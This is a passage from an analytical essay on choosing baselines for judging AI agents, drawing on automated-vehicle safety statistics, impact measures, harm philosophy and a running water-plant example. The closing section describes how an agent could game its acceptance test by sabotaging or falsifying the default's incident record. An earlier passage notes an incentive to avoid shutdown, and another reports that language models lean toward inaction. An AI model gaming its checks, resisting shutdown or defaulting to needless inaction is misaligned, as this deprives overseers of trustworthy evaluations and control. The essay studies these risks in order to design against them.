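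Like the methods based on the deployed policy's record, quantilizers and divergence limits rule out good actions that no person would try, such as using a new chemical. They also make plans with many unusual steps nearly impossible. If a plan has ten steps and the operator would take each with a probability of one in ten, she would complete it once in ten billion attempts, and a quantilizer over whole plans with f = 1/5 would choose it at most five times in ten billion.

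Kosoy treats this limitation as a tradeoff for safety, but it comes from quantilization, not from her principle. The new chemical would satisfy the Hippocratic inequality if the AI had good evidence that the user would be better off in every world it takes seriously. Kosoy offers quantilization only as proof that some useful method exists, and suggests that stronger assumptions, such as a roughly rational user, might permit better ones. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar tradeoff, expecting an agent that stays close to human behavior to do better than people, though not as well as an unrestricted agent could.

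## Using measured human performance: the case of automated driving

Limits based on one person's policy depend on predicting what that person would do. A designer can avoid this prediction by measuring what many people do and comparing the agent with those measurements. This approach is most developed for driving. Police record crashes, governments estimate how many miles people drive, and several lawmakers have made the human driver the default that an automated car must match.

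### The human driver in law

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, it needs no driver within the conditions it was designed for, called its *operational design domain*. UN Regulation 157 covers the approval of Level 3 systems, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers Level 4. Both require a car to be free of "unreasonable" risk. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), both call a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This is the acceptance rule with a margin of zero, where V is minus the risk and the default is a careful driver.

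The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles ensuring that authorized cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". When Nolte and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no detailed rules under the Act. They summarize its standard as "at least as good as human drivers", which omits "careful and competent", the words that make the standard stricter than the average human driver.

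German law contains three different standards:

- One clause allows a car to operate if it does not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk of local traffic. The default here is the average driver, and the margin is zero.
- Another requires tests suited to showing that the car is safer than human-driven vehicles, so the margin is positive.
- A third withdraws a permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". This clause has no default, and every human driver would fail it.

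Nolte and colleagues call these standards contradictory and expect them to cause legal uncertainty. They also criticize the UN and EU rules for not defining safety or risk. Under Regulation 157, an authority could compare a car with a careful driver on crashes, broken traffic rules or disruption to traffic. A car that stops whenever its system is uncertain might rarely crash but often disrupt traffic. The EU regulation ties the comparison to the operational design domain, but Regulation 157 doesn't, so it leaves open whether a system that only drives on highways has to match careful drivers on highways or on roads in general.

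### Which drivers, and on which roads

Average human driving performance includes that of people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) distinguish between how people actually drive and how well a person could drive, and consider both legitimate comparisons. Their study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares human drivers with the driverless taxis that Waymo operates in several US cities.

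Waymo's own published comparison also uses all local drivers as the baseline, because the company wants to measure its effect on the status quo. Before releasing new software, Waymo compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It doesn't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition.

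To see how much this matters, suppose that people drive 10% of their miles impaired or distracted, and that 40% of crashes happen in those miles. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in four cities had 4.06 crashes per million miles. The remaining drivers would then have 4.06 × 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 2.7. Waymo's driverless cars in Austin had 3.60 crashes per million miles in 2024, and the verdict on them depends on the human population:

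| Human default | Crashes per million miles | Waymo in Austin (3.60) |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in four cities, without freeways | 4.06 | Passes |
| All drivers in Austin, without freeways | 3.48 | Fails |
| All drivers in the US, all roads (2022) | 3.3 | Fails |
| Attentive drivers in four cities (assumed shares) | 2.7 | Fails |

The Austin rate comes from only two crashes. With one fewer crash, it would be 1.8 and the cars would pass in every row, so the table is not evidence that Waymo drives badly in Austin. It does show that someone who chooses the human population after seeing the results can often determine whether the cars pass.

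The local comparison is usually the fairest, since human drivers in Austin face the same streets and traffic as the automated cars there. Pooling four cities adds human drivers from Phoenix, who had 4.63 crashes per million miles, and San Francisco, who had 2.40.

### Modeling a careful driver

There are no crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so regulators and engineers use models of such drivers. A model specifies, for instance, how soon the driver would brake when another car cuts in. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026) object that the existing models follow fixed rules and handle only situations with one to three road users. They also cite studies that found the models inaccurate.

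They propose instead training a large model on more than 7.5 million paths of road users, which they extracted from drone videos, but they report no trained model. A developer could use such a model to see where a car's braking or speed falls in the range of human behavior in the same situation. Drones film careless drivers as well as careful ones, so somebody would still have to decide which part of the range counts as competent.

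Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, make that decision explicit. They measured how hard people braked in 11,701 recorded examples of a car cutting in, and graded each test by the braking it requires. A test is medium-risk if only between 1% and 10% of the recorded drivers braked that hard, and high-risk if fewer than 1% did. They excluded tests that require harder braking than anyone in the data managed. A single collision in any remaining test is a failure, so a car has to handle situations that require harder braking than 99% of drivers showed. Most of those drivers never needed to brake that hard, so the percentile doesn't measure how hard they could have braked.

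Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed 6 of 14 kinds of test. They also estimated that it would crash about 3,000 times per million miles in simulated city traffic, compared with 3 times for the average driver in Michigan. Its crash rate is about a thousand times higher, so it makes no difference which human drivers we compare it with.

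Even when Autoware passed a test, it was often overcautious. In most tests with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, it waited several seconds after the person had crossed. Such waits would annoy the drivers behind, but a default based only on collisions permits them.

### Which crashes count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the same distance, average drivers would have had 841 more such crashes. The calculation works as follows:

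1. Count every Waymo vehicle in a crash where anyone involved reported an injury, whoever was at fault. US operators have to report these crashes to the federal government.
2. Take police records of injury crashes in the same areas, and divide the number of passenger vehicles involved by the miles that such vehicles drove. Leave out freeways.
3. Give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are generally higher in the denser parts of a city.
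4. Raise the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. A federal study puts these at 32% of injury crashes.

The unit in the second step matters a good deal because crashes in police records involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the US had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If an analyst divides a company's crashed vehicles by its miles and compares the result with the crash rate of 1.9, a fleet that crashes as often as people do seems over 70% worse.

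The reduction remains large without the fourth step, the correction for unreported crashes. If police learn of 68% of injury crashes, the uncorrected human rate is 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and the reduction is 74%. Waymo also compares crashes in which an airbag inflated, without any correction, and finds 82% fewer than for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues adjust for unreported crashes by lowering the count for automated cars instead of raising the count for human drivers. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024, excluded about a quarter (for instance because a person was driving), and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the others to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The judgments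 are subjective, but they rest on different assumptions from Waymo's and lead to a similar result. The study isn't completely independent, because the mileage comes from Waymo, the only company that publishes enough mileage data.

The two analyses disagree much more about the human drivers than about the cars. For San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area and Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower human figure. But a company whose cars had 3 injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate by Waymo's method and more than twice the human rate by Teoh and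 colleagues'.

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain why Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco but 76% fewer in Phoenix.

Injury counts also favor cars that travel empty, because there are fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' comparison. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk could be a real benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

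It remains uncertain how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on fatal crashes. The cars had none in the roughly 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. At the human rate of 0.022 per million miles, average drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it considers even its present mileage too small. It also doesn't claim that fewer crashes prove its cars "safe enough", which it assesses in a separate safety case before each release. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

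### California's freeway bar

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. There were no injuries or collisions. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

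Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after several cars entered construction closures, and it only began to restart them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The DMV noted that the November incident happened despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before they can return (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*).

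The 82% reduction in injuries excludes freeways, where Waymo has too few miles for a comparison. The DMV let the cars keep driving on city streets, so its decision did not overrule that figure.

The order does show that a good average isn't enough for this regulator. The three cars in the closure hit nothing, so they don't raise the crash rate. The DMV based its finding on the danger to the people working there, and its published reasons don't include how often human drivers enter closures. The condition for returning also concerns particular situations, not an overall rate. Similarly, under California's newer rules for automated vehicles, a company whose cars enter a closed emergency area may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

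Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), had argued against this kind of judgment in July, after the IIHS study appeared. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that regulators should rely on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he adds that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. His argument is strongest if the bar sends passengers back to more dangerous human drivers. There are too few freeway miles to know whether it does so there.

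There is a good reason to treat a fleet differently from a population of drivers, though. When one person drives into a construction zone, we learn little about the next driver. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all, and three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. The same software could do much more harm at the next closure if workers are standing in the lane. A company can also correct a shared fault in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

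The bar is also easier to justify under the careful and competent standard than under the average, because a careful driver would almost never ignore a closure, though some average drivers do. A designer who wants this protection can set a separate limit for each serious kind of failure, in addition to the overall comparison. The limits need to cover near misses, because waiting for enough injuries to compare rates would allow the harm they are meant to prevent.

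### When people no longer work without AI

A measured human default describes people at a particular time. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the human crash rate in San Francisco fell from 2.72 per million miles in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024, while the rate in Phoenix rose from 4.56 to 5.55. An automated car with 2.4 crashes per million miles in San Francisco would beat the 2023 default but not the 2024 one. These shifts may partly reflect changes in reporting, but a default fixed at 2023 rates would be wrong either way.

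Automation also changes the default, because the "human" crash rate increasingly measures people together with software. Waymo estimates that automatic emergency braking, now common in new cars, prevents about half of the crashes in which a driver runs into the car ahead. Insurance data give an idea of the size of the effect. In a 25-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's rate is 8% of the first group's and 10% of the second's, so people in newer cars have roughly a fifth fewer claims than drivers overall. Better crash protection and differences between the drivers may account for part of this.

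For Waymo the two defaults lead to nearly the same conclusion, but a weaker system could improve on only one of them. Suppose the operators at the water plant, who have 9 contamination incidents a year, start using a program that warns them of mistakes, and their count falls to 3. Candidate C, with 4 incidents, is better than the operators alone but worse than the operators with the program. If the plant can keep both the operators and the program, C has to have fewer than 3 incidents to be an improvement. The original count of 9 is still useful for judging whether automation as a whole has helped.

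After a few years, it may be impossible to measure the figure of 9 again. Old records come from different equipment and water. New measurements require operators to work without the program, and those who agree may be the ones who benefit least from it. If the other operators are out of practice, they will do worse without the program than they did before, which lowers the default and makes any candidate look better.

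A randomized trial doesn't solve this if people can choose which work goes into it. Suppose a software company has 200 tasks. Half take a programmer 10 hours alone and 4 hours with AI, and the other half take 5 hours either way. If the company assigns all 200 at random, the average is 7.5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, a saving of 40%. But if the programmers don't want to do the long tasks by hand and withhold three quarters of them before the assignment, the remaining 125 tasks average 6 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, so the saving appears to be only 20%.

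The missing tasks also distort the default, making it too strict. An agent that averages 7 hours on the company's full workload is faster than unaided programmers, who would need 7.5, but it fails against the trial's figure of 6 hours. Lost practice makes the default too lenient, and an organization may not know which effect is larger.

The company could reduce the problem by drawing tasks from its work queue and recording which ones people refuse to do without AI. It could also measure unaided work before introducing the AI, and afterwards have everyone take turns working without it, so that the comparison group is not limited to volunteers. People would work more slowly during these turns. In work such as water treatment, there may also be incidents that the AI would have prevented, and at some point the plant could no longer justify the turns for the sake of a measurement.

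## Judging one case under all three defaults, and what to do when the default does harm

The water plant has three candidates and three defaults, which makes nine comparisons. Inaction here means nobody doses the water. The counts are exact and the margin is zero, so a candidate passes if it has no more contamination incidents per year than the default.

| Candidate | Against inaction (40) | Against the deployed controller (12) | Against human operators (9) |
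|---|---|---|---|
| A (15) | Passes, 25 fewer | Fails, 3 more | Fails, 6 more |
| B (10) | Passes, 30 fewer | Passes, 2 fewer | Fails, 1 more |
| C (4) | Passes, 36 fewer | Passes, 8 fewer | Passes, 5 fewer |

C passes against every default, so the engineers could adopt it without settling which default is right. The choice of default matters for A and B. If the default is inaction, the plant could replace its controller with A and have 25% more incidents than it has now. If the default is human behavior, the plant would have to reject B, which improves on the controller, even if it no longer has operators who could do better. The controller it already runs would also fail against the operators.

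### What a distance penalty charges

Suppose a distance penalty charges λ for each incident by which a candidate differs from the default, in either direction.

| Candidate | Charge from inaction | Charge from the controller | Charge from the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (15) | 25λ | 3λ | 6λ |
| B (10) | 30λ | 2λ | 1λ |
| C (4) | 36λ | 8λ | 5λ |

With inaction as the default, C receives the largest penalty, all of it for preventing 36 incidents. A policy with 76 incidents would receive the same penalty. With the controller as the default, C receives a penalty of 8λ for an improvement, while A receives only 3λ for making things worse.

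Whether these penalties change the agent's choice depends on the task reward. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for keeping the water clear, which all three candidates do, and nothing for leaving it undosed. With inaction as the default and λ = 0.1, A scores 7.5, B scores 7 and C scores 6.4, so the agent prefers A, the most dangerous candidate. Once λ is above 0.4, even A scores below zero, and the agent's best choice is not to dose. If the task reward is instead one point per incident prevented, C remains the best choice until λ reaches 1.

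A designer who can count incidents would normally put them in the task reward and use the penalty only for effects nobody thought to list.

### Permitting, rewarding and excusing idleness

The objection that a bad default licenses inaction can mean that the rule permits inaction, that the rule rewards it, or that inaction is morally excused.

A zero-margin floor set at inaction always permits idleness, because an idle agent matches the default. It also permits an agent to cause as much harm as inaction would allow. An agent that prevented all 40 incidents and then contaminated the water 40 times would pass. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die either way, so the bombing is no worse than inaction, yet most people would say the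 drone harmed them. With the deployed controller as the default, the floor forbids idleness at the plant, because an idle agent would allow 40 incidents and the controller allows 12.

A distance penalty can reward idleness, as the scores above show, but the floor doesn't, because an agent gains nothing under it by choosing 40 incidents over 4. But where a rule leaves the choice open, something else has to determine it, such as cost or the agent's own tendencies.

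Some language models lean toward inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering by the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that decides by what happens to the deer should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model that answers "no" to both has chosen inaction regardless of the result.

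The rate of double inaction ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended instead to intervene in both versions, which it did 22.7% of the time. These rates are probably high for ordinary decisions, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average was 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full pool. The eight models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, when an agent has this tendency, its choice depends partly on how someone describes the default.

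Neither a floor nor a penalty settles whether an agent is excused for doing nothing. The principles Anthropic has published for its model Claude distinguish between whether refusing is permitted and whether it is excused. A short list of hard constraints forbids Claude, for instance, to give serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude can always satisfy these constraints by refusing, because they restrict only its own actions and don't require it to prevent attacks by others. But Anthropic also tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, since refusing has downsides too.

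### Krakovna and Shimi on what the agent caused

Krakovna holds that what happens without the agent is not part of the agent's impact. She defended this view in July 2020 in the comments on her post, where she replied as Vika to the user adamShimi. Shimi had in mind the example of the car and the pedestrian, where a no-op leads to a death. He argued that the default is not always what should happen, so an impact measure should put a value on it. The agent would then depart from a bad default and be penalized for changing a good one.

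Krakovna replied that the default describes what happens anyway, not what should happen, so that the agent has no reason to interfere. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Shimi still felt that killing someone through inaction differs from inaction that kills nobody. Krakovna compared an idle agent to one that nobody deployed. If someone dies while the agent is idle, she wrote, the death is neither the agent's responsibility nor part of its impact. She suspected that the word "killing" made the case seem different because it already implies responsibility.

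Shimi also suggested comparing each option with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive, so that the death would count as a bigger change than braking. TurnTrout liked this default but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because the agent is running now and letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

Krakovna's answer is a good reason not to penalize an agent for every misfortune in the world. It is weaker as a claim about responsibility, because deploying an agent that then does nothing often has different results from never deploying it. The car would not be moving toward the pedestrian if nobody had deployed it, and the controller would still be dosing the plant's water if nobody had installed the new agent.

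### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers have tried to separate doing harm from allowing it by asking whether the harm would have happened without the agent. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) describes this test and its problems. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, because the swimmer would have lived if that person had never existed. Someone who watches a stranger drown only allows it. But suppose an SS officer, Franz, tortures a prisoner to death, and a colleague would have done the same if Franz had stayed at home. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, which is plainly wrong.

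Jonathan Bennett objects to the further step from "it would have happened without me" to "I am not responsible". Unlike an absent person, someone who was there and could have prevented the harm made a choice about it that we can judge. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is running and able to dose the water.

Many philosophers still think that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn explain this by distinguishing negative rights against interference from positive rights to aid, and arguing that overriding a negative right usually requires a stronger justification. On this view, people have a duty to rescue, but it is weaker than their duty not to injure. Quinn adds that an unjustified failure to help can be as bad as an unjustified injury. This fits a pair of cases from James Rachels. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath.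 In the second, a man who had planned to do the same finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die.

Part of the case for allowing people to stand by may not extend to machines. Woollard argues that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if we may sometimes withhold them from others who need them. Frances Kamm notes that reasons based on the victim's status apply to machines as well as people, while reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. A dosing agent doesn't sacrifice a life of its own by dosing, so its inaction is harder to excuse than a bystander's, although its owners may bear some of the burden of helping.

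It isn't clear that an idle agent at the plant only *allows* contamination. Jeff McMahan's test for withdrawing protection depends on who provided it, whether it needs continued effort and whether it is already working. By that test, an agent that stops its own dosing allows harm, while an agent that switches off somebody else's controller does harm. But Foot thinks that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled, and an agent that the plant relies on for dosing resembles that actor. Even if the agent only allows the harm, that doesn't excuse it, just as it doesn't excuse parents who don't feed their children.

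An agent may also have created the danger earlier. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can now either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Jason Hanna's discussion of such cases suggests that the poisoner has to warn the one victim, although a bystander would normally save the five. Similarly, a car that has accelerated toward a crossing has a stronger duty to stop than a passerby has to help. A stepwise inaction default ignores this stronger duty because it takes the car's current speed as given.

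Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that a strong preference for allowing harm over doing it seems to require us to do as little as possible, because almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the action raises someone's risk of harm, judged in advance. On her view, an agent need not stay idle just because its actions have unpredictable consequences.

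### Counterfactual harm

The acceptance rule adds up gains and losses, so it cannot distinguish a policy that harms nobody from one that harms some people and helps others more. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the losses separately:

**harm = average of [U(default action) − U(actual action)]₊**

U is the affected person's utility, and the bracket with a plus sign again keeps only positive differences. The average covers what might have happened to *the same person* under the default action, given what did happen. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, so weighing harm and benefit equally gives the same result as the usual comparison of expected utilities.

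Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. With no treatment as the default, and assuming that the treatments work equally often in patients who would have recovered anyway, 1,000 patients divide as follows:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
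|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, recover | 300 | 400 |
| Would have recovered untreated, die | 0 | 100 |
| Net gain | 300 | 300 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0.1 |

An agent that looks only at recovery rates has no preference between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is now how strongly the agent avoids causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, so it beats treatment 2 only if λ is above 3, and it never beats treatment 1. Unlike a distance penalty, this method doesn't penalize rescues.

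A large reduction in harm can require only a small loss of benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trial results, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. But the method needs a causal model of what would have happened to each patient, which outcome statistics alone can't provide. Statistics may only give a range for the harm. At the plant, C's 4 incidents could all be among the 40 that would have happened without dosing, or dosing errors could have caused all 4. So C causes between 0 and 4 incidents compared with inaction. Compared with the controller, A causes between 3 and 15.

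An agent that carries out the default action causes no harm by definition. If the default is no dosing, an idle agent does no harm, however many people fall ill. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* addresses this by choosing a different default for each question. When a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment, the default is that treatment, so the neglect is harmful. When a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, the default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, though the failure to help may still be wrong. An agent that the plant installed for dosing is more like the doctor. If its default is the controller, doing nothing causes between 28 and 40 incidents of harm. The formula can't establish whether an agent has a duty to act, so that has to be decided separately.

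Beckers and colleagues object that the default action can itself harm someone. A doctor prescribes a drug according to the guidelines, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the prescription does no harm according to the formula. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default here, because the question is about the drug and not the doctor's conduct. That gives a sensible answer, but judging the doctor's conduct would then require a different default for the same prescription.

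Under the basic formula, the drone causes no harm compared with not bombing, because the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. Richens and colleagues can instead hold the rebels' behavior fixed as it actually was, with no attack. The refugees would then have lived without the bombing, so the drone is responsible for their deaths. But suppose Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Here Eve's behavior should change with Alice's, or the formula counts an act of mercy as harm. The modeler has to decide which effects to include, and Beckers and colleagues complain that this allows too much freedom to get the desired answer.

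### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default *utility*, a level of well-being that need not come from any particular action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for that person than the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose the default level at the plant is 5 incidents a year. An agent that does nothing causes harm, because 40 incidents a year is worse than 5 and dosing was possible. The controller and the operators also cause harm if C is available, so existing practice isn't automatically acceptable. The doctor in the allergy case causes harm too, despite following the guidelines.

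The second condition matters when nobody can reach the default level. If surgery can only temporarily relieve an incurable disease, a successful operation still leaves the patient below the normal level of health. It would be odd to call the operation harmful when every alternative is worse.

The verdict can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5 if the car hits the fence, 0 if it hits the stationary car and 1 if he is unhurt. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob, but Beckers and colleagues don't count this as *strict* harm because it prevented something worse. Bob says that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had warned him. If he is right and the model includes a warning, the car strictly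 harmed him.

People can also disagree about the right level. A waiter in the United States can reasonably expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him, while in much of Europe a customer who leaves none merely fails to benefit the waiter. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the level, and see this flexibility as an advantage.

Richens and colleagues reply that a level applied to outcomes can't distinguish between people with different duties. Suppose Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared to if Alice had given him her golf clubs. To count the robbery as harm, we have to set the level above how well off Bob is afterwards. But Bob would have been better off if Alice had given him the clubs, so under the definition she harmed him too. Most people would say that she only failed to help. This matters less for an agent with a definite job, such as dosing water,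 because the job already establishes a duty.

### Repairing the rule

The engineers could change the acceptance rule so that a bad default no longer allows the agent to stay idle. The table applies some possible limits to the plant's figures.

| Rule | Most incidents allowed | No dosing (40) | A (15) | B (10) | C (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than inaction | 40 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
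| At least 25% fewer than inaction | 30 | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No worse than the best default | 9 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| At least 25% fewer than the operators | 6.75 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Absolute limit of 5 | 5 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Absolute limit of 3 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

**Maximizing subject to the floor.** The engineers could keep the first rule and choose the passing policy with the fewest incidents, which is C under all three defaults. But this brings back the search for the highest score, which the acceptance rule was meant to avoid. A fourth candidate that hid most of its incidents might report only 1 and beat C. The choice also depends on what the plant maximizes. If it wants the cheapest policy that meets the inaction floor, it may well choose not to dose.

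**Taking the best of the three defaults.** This rule is

**accept policy p if V(p) ≥ the largest of V(inaction), V(deployed policy) and V(human behavior)**

It rules out idleness unless idleness is as good as both alternatives. But it may also lead the plant to reject a real improvement. If C doesn't exist and the operators have left, the plant rejects B and stays at 12 incidents when it could have had 10. To avoid this, the engineers could count only defaults that someone can still carry out.

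Another problem is that when estimates are noisy, the default with the best estimate tends to look better than it is. If all three defaults really had 12 incidents, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 1, the lowest estimate would average about 11.2.

The plant may also be able to do better than the best single default by combining two of them. Suppose the operators have 2 incidents a year during floods and 7 at other times, while the controller has 7 during floods and 5 at other times. Using the operators during floods and the controller otherwise would give 7 incidents a year. A new policy with 8 would beat every default but still be worse than this combination.

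**Adding an absolute limit.** An absolute limit can rule out customary harm. A limit of 5 incidents a year, for example, rejects all three defaults as well as A and B. But a limit alone can allow things to get worse. With a limit of 14, the plant could replace its controller with a policy that has two more incidents a year. Requiring a candidate to meet both the limit and the floor prevents this.

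With a limit of 3 incidents a year, no policy passes. If the plant then keeps its controller, it has 12 incidents a year instead of the 4 it would have with C, and if it stops dosing, it has 40. The engineers could instead use the floor to decide whether to switch and the limit to decide whether to keep looking. They would install C now and continue to search for a policy with 3 or fewer.

That compromise doesn't suit actions that nobody should take, whatever the benefit. An agent can always comply with a limit on *actions*, such as a ban on a certain chemical, by refusing. Anthropic's hard constraints work this way. For example, Anthropic accepts that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's much more dangerous attack. A limit on *outcomes* can forbid inaction, but the agent may then have no way to satisfy it.

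**Requiring a positive margin.** Any positive margin over inaction rules out doing nothing, but a small one permits almost everything else. To exclude A, the plant would have to require a cut of more than 25 incidents relative to inaction, which in effect sets an absolute limit. Against a better default, even a modest margin can be too strict. If the plant requires 6 fewer incidents than the operators have, the limit is 3 and C fails. A percentage margin scales with the default, but the plant would still reject some small improvements, and several of these could have added up to a large one.

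**Handing the case to a person.** The agent could accept a policy when all three defaults give the same verdict and otherwise ask a person. C would go ahead, while A, B and idleness would go to the person. This leaves the moral judgment to someone who can consider duties, costs and who bears the risk. But psychological research reviewed by Lee and colleagues has found that people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, so a reviewer may favor inaction for no good reason.

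The engineers also have to decide in advance who or what will dose the water during the review. If the review takes four weeks and incidents are spread evenly over the year, the plant can expect about 3.1 incidents in that time with no dosing, 0.9 with the controller and 0.7 with the operators.

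## Checking whether the agent can worsen or redefine its default

So far we have treated the counts of 40, 12 and 9 incidents at the water plant as fixed, but a real agent may be able to change them. It could disconnect the controller that would take over if the agent stopped, alter the controller's incident log, or do so much of the dosing that the operators lose their skill. Each of these would make the default worse, or make it look worse, and so make it easier to beat.

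### Scores and pass marks

If the designer rewards the agent for its improvement over the default, V(p) − V(d), then lowering V(d) by one unit raises the score as much as raising V(p) by one unit, so the agent does whichever is easier. It can even gain by performing worse itself, as long as the default worsens more. If candidate B lets its incident count rise from 10 to 11 while adding 4 incidents to the controller's 12, its score rises from 2 to 5, although both policies now deliver worse water.

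If the agent can't affect V(d), subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

The acceptance rule is a threshold and gives no extra credit for a larger improvement. The table shows what happens if someone raises the controller's recorded count from 12 to 16.

| Candidate | Improvement over 12 | Improvement over 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A (15) | −3, fails | 1, passes |
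| B (10) | 2, passes | 6, passes |
| C (4) | 8, passes | 12, passes |

Under a score, all three candidates gain 4 points from the false record. Under a pass mark with a margin of zero, only A gains, because B and C would have passed anyway. A larger margin gives more candidates a reason to falsify the record. If the plant requires 5 fewer incidents than the controller, B also needs the false record to pass.

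Noisy tests have a similar effect. With a standard error of 1.5, raising the controller's count from 12 to 16 would increase B's chance of passing the 95% test from about 38% to 99%. So a worse default can help even a candidate that is better, if the test might reject it by chance.

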